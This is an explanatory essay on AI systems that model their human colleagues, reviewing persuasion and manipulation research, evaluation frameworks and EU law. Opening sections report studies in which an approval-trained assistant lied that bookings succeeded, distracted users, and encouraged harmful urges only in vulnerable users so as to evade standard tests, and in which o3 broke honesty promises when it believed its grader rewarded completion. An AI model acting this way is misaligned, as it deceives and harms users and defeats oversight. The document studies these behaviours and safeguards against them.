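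In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

In another setting, users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Only 2% of the users would reward the assistant for encouraging these urges. It learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or too dependent on the assistant, but it still learned to target those users when the researchers left out the direct hint.

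The assistant learned to tell users apart because it earned more approval that way. Similarly, the kitchen agents described earlier stored information about a partner's speed only if they could use it to assign jobs. Singling out certain users makes the manipulation hard to notice. Most users would see nothing wrong in their own conversations, and the version that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to distract users from the booking instead.

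No real people took part, and the researchers admit that some of the settings were unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a few real users give approval that rewards harm, which seems likely. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

More recent evidence comes from the training of OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise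 to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In coding tasks with harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader's preference more on average, though the strength of this trend varied by task. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

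This experiment shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about whoever judges its work. The grader was a program, and the model didn't manipulate anybody. But if a colleague's approval becomes the training signal, the colleague is the judge, and the booking assistant shows that this can lead to manipulation.

A stored record of the user may have a similar effect without further training. Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State with 38 people, which found that chatbots with memory were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The chatbots also repeated users' political outlook back to them, for example when summarising the news. An assistant that remembers Priya's view of a project could likewise confirm it when she needs to hear about a problem.

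### Does it help to know the individual?

The best-known evidence that personal information makes an AI more persuasive is weaker than it first appeared. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Half of the GPT-4 opponents and half of the human opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

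GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it. The odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. But because both the opponent and the information differed, measuring the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

The original article reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result in September 2026 because of a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). The information may have helped a lot, but the result is also consistent with no effect. Personal information didn't seem to help human debaters at all.

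A much larger study points to a small benefit from using personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, and measured their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. They tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and the other two trained the model on these along with demographic and political details. The table compares the average benefit of personalization with that of other changes.

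| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the individual | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a program that predicts changes of opinion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of reading one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

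Personal information never added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used. By comparison, a conversation with a model simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points.

The program that chose replies worked much like the agent writing to Priya. At each turn, the language model produced at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most, given the conversation so far. For the open models, this helped about five times as much as using personal information did on average. The gain was smaller, at 0.63 points, for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. An AI can therefore become more persuasive by knowing how people in general react to an argument, even if it knows very little about the person it is talking to.

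The most persuasive AI models also made the most factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion made those claims less accurate. A message full of factual claims can seem informative while leaving someone with less accurate beliefs.

The two studies don't really contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, so their wide interval includes a small benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect far more precisely, but only for political opinions and the information they collected. An article in Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, suggests that demographic details may be too broad to help much, and that chat histories could reveal more because people confide in chatbots. That is plausible, but the British participants had also explained their opinions in their own words, and this added little.

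Research since then has not settled the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the AI's messages, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. In an experiment that PsyPost (2026) reports, an AI presented the same opposing arguments in different ways, and the researchers checked that the facts were the same in every version. Personalised messages and interactive chats changed people's attitudes no more than a single generic message did. This fits the view that conversations persuade people mainly through the information they contain, since conversations had a clear advantage when the AI was free to add more information.

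Tailoring messages to personality may work under narrower conditions. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three experiments with 618 people in total. Tailoring had limited and inconsistent effects when the AI could change what it said about a product or action, but it worked reliably when every message had to keep to the main features and only the style varied.

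*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a very small study of persuasion using information that people don't knowingly give. Its 24 participants argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it secretly used these data. Across the whole study, they moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without.

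This doesn't establish that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. In the conversations without data, the researchers also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, which may have made it sound more certain. After the researchers told people about the sensing, the ratings advantage of the chatbot with data fell to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. But these conversations always came last, so people may have been getting tired of arguing.

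### When the AI sits between colleagues

An AI may talk to each team member separately and learn things about them that their colleagues don't know. It then has to decide what to pass on, and the employer's interests may differ from the members'. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this conflict.

Two regional managers each decide how much to expand or cut back. Each knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease, and each privately wants a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The AI knows a company-wide forecast that determines how large the changes should be. It tells both managers something about the forecast, they report to it, and it passes each report unchanged to the other manager. They then choose their plans. Each manager tries to minimise:

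(1 − γ) × (own plan − preferred plan)² + γ × (own plan − colleague's plan)²

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of coordination. The firm's formula is similar but uses the plans the firm would prefer.

Managers adjust their plans partly to suit each other, so each has a reason to exaggerate. A manager who wants a mild expansion may claim to want a strong one, because the colleague will move only part of the way. If the forecast warrants only small changes, exaggerating would pull the colleague too far, so managers do better to be honest. They benefit from exaggerating when the forecast warrants large changes. Their reports then no longer show how strong a response they want, although they still report honestly whether conditions warrant an increase or a decrease.

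A precise forecast helps the managers plan but can make them less open with each other. If coordination matters little, the firm may do best to give them only a range when the forecast is near the point where they start to gain from exaggerating, and the exact forecast otherwise. This keeps the managers honest in more cases, though the firm still accepts some loss of honesty in return for better forecasts. The managers may not want that trade, because they benefit more than the firm does when colleagues know and accommodate their preferences.

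In Sinchaisri and Wang's example of this policy, the forecast lies between 1.01 and 1.35, and the AI gives only a range when the forecast is between about 1.10 and 1.30. In the 14% of cases where the forecast is higher, the managers stop revealing their preferences. The paper's formulas imply that the policy lowers the firm's expected loss by about 0.2% and raises each manager's by about 0.9%, compared with the managers talking directly without a forecast.

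These differences are tiny, but they can be larger when managers may want to move in the opposite direction from the firm. In one such case with strong coordination, a policy found by numerical search cut the firm's loss by about 4.9% and raised the managers' average loss by about 3.7%, both compared with revealing the whole forecast. But if everybody agrees on the direction and coordination matters enough, revealing the whole forecast is best for the firm and also leaves the managers better off than talking directly.

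The managers in this model are perfectly rational and know the AI's policy, and the AI never lies to them. It therefore doesn't manipulate them by the definition used here, but they can still end up worse off. If both managers had to agree before the firm could introduce the AI, the firm would sometimes need to make its forecasts vaguer in more cases to win their consent. In the model, managers also decide what to reveal about their preferences. An assistant that had read months of their messages might already know those preferences, in which case being vague would no longer protect them.

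None of these studies observed an AI manipulating colleagues in a real workplace. The persuasion experiments mostly used short conversations with strangers, often about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but they didn't test daily influence by the same AI. Months of shared work would give an AI more evidence about a person and more chances to use it. They would also give the person more chances to notice the manipulation, as Priya would when the old accounts stopped working.

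A workplace study would have to record what the AI predicted about each person, which messages it could have sent and which one it chose. It would also have to measure what the person understood separately from whether they agreed, because if a firm records only approvals, the agent that hides the missing test will look like the better teammate.

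## Limits on what an AI teammate may infer and do

Priya's employer could limit what the agent infers about her, how long it keeps those inferences, who can see them and what it may use them for. Each limit would prevent some harms but make the agent less useful.

### What the AI infers and keeps

The simplest rule is to let an AI infer only what the shared job requires. An agent that prepares software releases needs to know which logs Priya has read and whether she understands how old accounts work, but not her age or politics. In an explicit model, engineers can enforce this by leaving out entries for anything else. A narrow model may be enough for some jobs, as with the Socratic coach, which tracked only where each player was heading.

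Language models are harder to restrict because they can pick up personal details from ordinary conversation. The rule is also weak protection against manipulation. To hide the missing test, the agent only needs to know what Priya checks before she approves a release, and that information is clearly relevant to the task. Details about the individual also added little in the British persuasion study, so restricting the data probably protects Priya's privacy more than her independence.

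It also has a price. An agent that knows when Priya is tired could save a difficult decision for the morning.

Similar limits apply to storage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs (Article 5(1)(c)) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (Article 5(1)(e)). Deleting old records may be less harmful than it seems, since the models in HorizonBench often relied on preferences that users no longer had. But users then have to keep repeating information that the AI has deleted. Deletion also doesn't stop a language model from inferring the same thing again in the next conversation.

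### Showing people the AI's picture of them

People could correct an AI's model of them if they could see it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot that is now very old. They trained probes on artificial conversations to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's network. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on artificial conversations not used in training.

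A panel beside the chat showed the current guesses, each with a confidence percentage. Users could also set a value themselves, which changed the network's internal state and often its answers. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

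Nineteen people then asked the system for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' scores on artificial conversations. Across all turns, it was right about men 70.4% of the time and about women 58.6%. The system suggested dresses to one man who had never mentioned his gender.

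Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's model of them, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. Nearly half used the controls to find biased answers. One who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got eight days after setting his status to low. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when it classified them as men. But five said it was uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about their privacy.

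The participants were mostly students and researchers, so other people might react differently. Correcting the panel can be unpleasant, since someone with little money may have to say so to get suitable advice. People also won't always enter the truth; one woman got better answers by telling the chatbot she was a man.

A workplace version would be more useful if it showed what the AI thinks a person knows. If Priya saw "has read the test log: 90%", she could correct it with one click, and her corrections would also measure how accurately the agent judges what she knows. The employer would have to decide whether her manager can see these estimates too. If her manager can, an estimate of her skill meant to help the agent divide up the work could end up in her performance review, and she would have a reason to hide her mistakes from the agent.

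A panel that lists saved notes is easier to build than one that reads a network's internal state, and the GDPR already gives people a right to see their personal data and have errors corrected (Articles 15 and 16). But such a list leaves out whatever the network infers as it runs.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Another approach changes what the AI gains by influencing people and leaves its model of them as it is. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) did this for recommenders, the programs that choose what people see online. A recommender trained to keep people engaged can succeed by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. The researchers therefore used simulated users to judge its recommendations in three ways, and trained a second version to do well on all three.

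| Whose tastes the recommendations had to suit | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender looked excellent when judged by the tastes it had helped create, but its recommendations were worthless by the users' original tastes. The penalty corrected this, though it lowered the score on current tastes by about 30%. These figures are for recommenders trained with the exact rules by which the simulated users' tastes changed. When the rules were estimated from data, the pattern was the same, but the score fell by only about 14%.

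This is much harder to apply to a colleague. Priya's preferences should change when she learns something, and an agent that convinces her to test old accounts before every release has helped her. The third row of the table allows for some natural change, but a company can't observe what Priya would have wanted if she had never worked with the agent. It would have to predict this, so the safeguard itself needs a detailed model of her.

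A penalty also covers only the kinds of influence someone has thought to measure, and a model may switch to other kinds, as the booking assistant did.

Instructing a model to be accurate can also help. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially move average belief in either direction, and people rated the ones that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracies. This is encouraging for cases in which an AI would have to make something up to mislead someone, but the instruction would not prevent the message to Priya that 212 tests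 passed, because that message is true.

### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies have begun to test models for manipulation before releasing them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a *critical capability level* for manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and if severe additional harm could reasonably result.

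Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate money, then compared the odds in the two groups. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of the chatbot group and 30% of the flashcard group signed, the odds would be 0.67 and 0.43, a ratio of about 1.6.

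Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. It stayed well below the level that would raise an alert, and the company judged it acceptable to release.

A much larger follow-up, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed public policy, how to split an imaginary investment between two funds, and which of two invented food supplements to take. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but one was told to use manipulative techniques and the other was told not to deceive anyone.

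On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were about equally effective. Counting cues is easy because a language model can do it, but here the count was not a good measure of how much influence the AI had.

The results also varied by topic and country. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than flashcards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes the test on one topic in one country could therefore do quite differently on another topic or in another country.

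Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out what happens after a bad result. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and makes a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must add safeguards and write a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must agree before the model is released. The framework leaves the company a lot of discretion. It gives no numerical threshold for manipulation, and if the company thinks a model is still far from the critical level, its response may include changing the alert threshold. The company describes this whole part of the framework as exploratory.

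Other developers also test for harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent outside testing. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* instead measures whether a model agrees to try to persuade. In August 2025, four leading models nearly always agreed to argue for conspiracy theories. Newer GPT and Claude models have improved, while Gemini has gotten worse.

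None of this closely matches Priya's situation. Google DeepMind's critical level covers people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm, so an agent that quietly steers its own colleagues might never reach it. The participants had only one conversation with an unfamiliar AI. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or maths.

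### The EU AI Act

The EU has gone further and banned some uses in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the article, but they aren't binding. According to BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*, the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

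Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only if all of these hold:

- the AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5(1)(b) similarly bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

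The fourth condition would exclude a lot of manipulation at work. If the agent waits until Priya is tired and, as a result, some customers can't log in the next day, the harm probably isn't significant. It could be if a hospital's agent did the same to a nurse checking a dose. The distortion can be either the aim or just the effect of the techniques, which matters for an agent that learned from people's approval to manipulate them. But a company could argue that such an agent's techniques weren't "purposefully" manipulative.

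Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of someone's body or behaviour. That includes faces, voices and, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, keystrokes. The ban doesn't cover inferring physical states such as pain or fatigue, or inferring emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The medical and safety exceptions are narrow, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that employers can't use them to look for burnout or depression.

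Here is how the emotion ban would probably apply to some models of a teammate:

| What the AI does at work | Under the emotion ban |
|---|---|
| Infers feelings from heart rate and pupil size, like the headset chatbot | Banned |
| Infers that Priya is annoyed from the wording of her messages | Outside |
| Detects that a pilot is tired | Outside |
| Estimates mental workload from heart rate | Unclear, since workload may not be an emotion |
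| Infers beliefs, preferences or skill from messages and work records | Outside |
| Predicts from eye movements what a worker means to do next | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, while the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ban as covering both. If that is right, some methods for predicting a teammate's next action would be illegal at work unless they served a medical or safety purpose.

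Models that fall outside the bans may still face other rules. Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The kitchen agents that gave each partner the job they were faster at would probably be high-risk if they did this with employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

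### How much should a teammate know?

People who want less modelling have good reasons. Employees can't easily refuse an AI their employer has chosen, and they may not know what it has inferred. Its mistakes can also fall more heavily on some groups than others, as they did on women in the dashboard study. An employer that collects information to help Priya can later use it to judge her.

The argument for more modelling is that an AI that knows little about someone still has to make assumptions about them, which may be wrong. It may then fail to warn a firefighter about a blocked stairwell, or give a doctor old test results as if they were new.

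These examples mostly depend on what a person has seen and believes about the job, while the strongest privacy objections concern feelings, health and background. A company could let the AI infer what people know and believe about the job, and restrict inferences about those more private matters, without losing much useful help. Fatigue and skill are harder cases because they are both personal and important to the work. The AI could ask about them, which at least lets people decline to answer, but questions take time, and the writing assistant that asked more questions did worse.

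The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to trust rules that limit how an AI uses information about its colleagues. People who expect the rules to hold can accept an AI that knows a lot about its colleagues. Others would prefer that the AI never collect the information, since the rules may change when the company gets a new owner or the agent gets a new objective.
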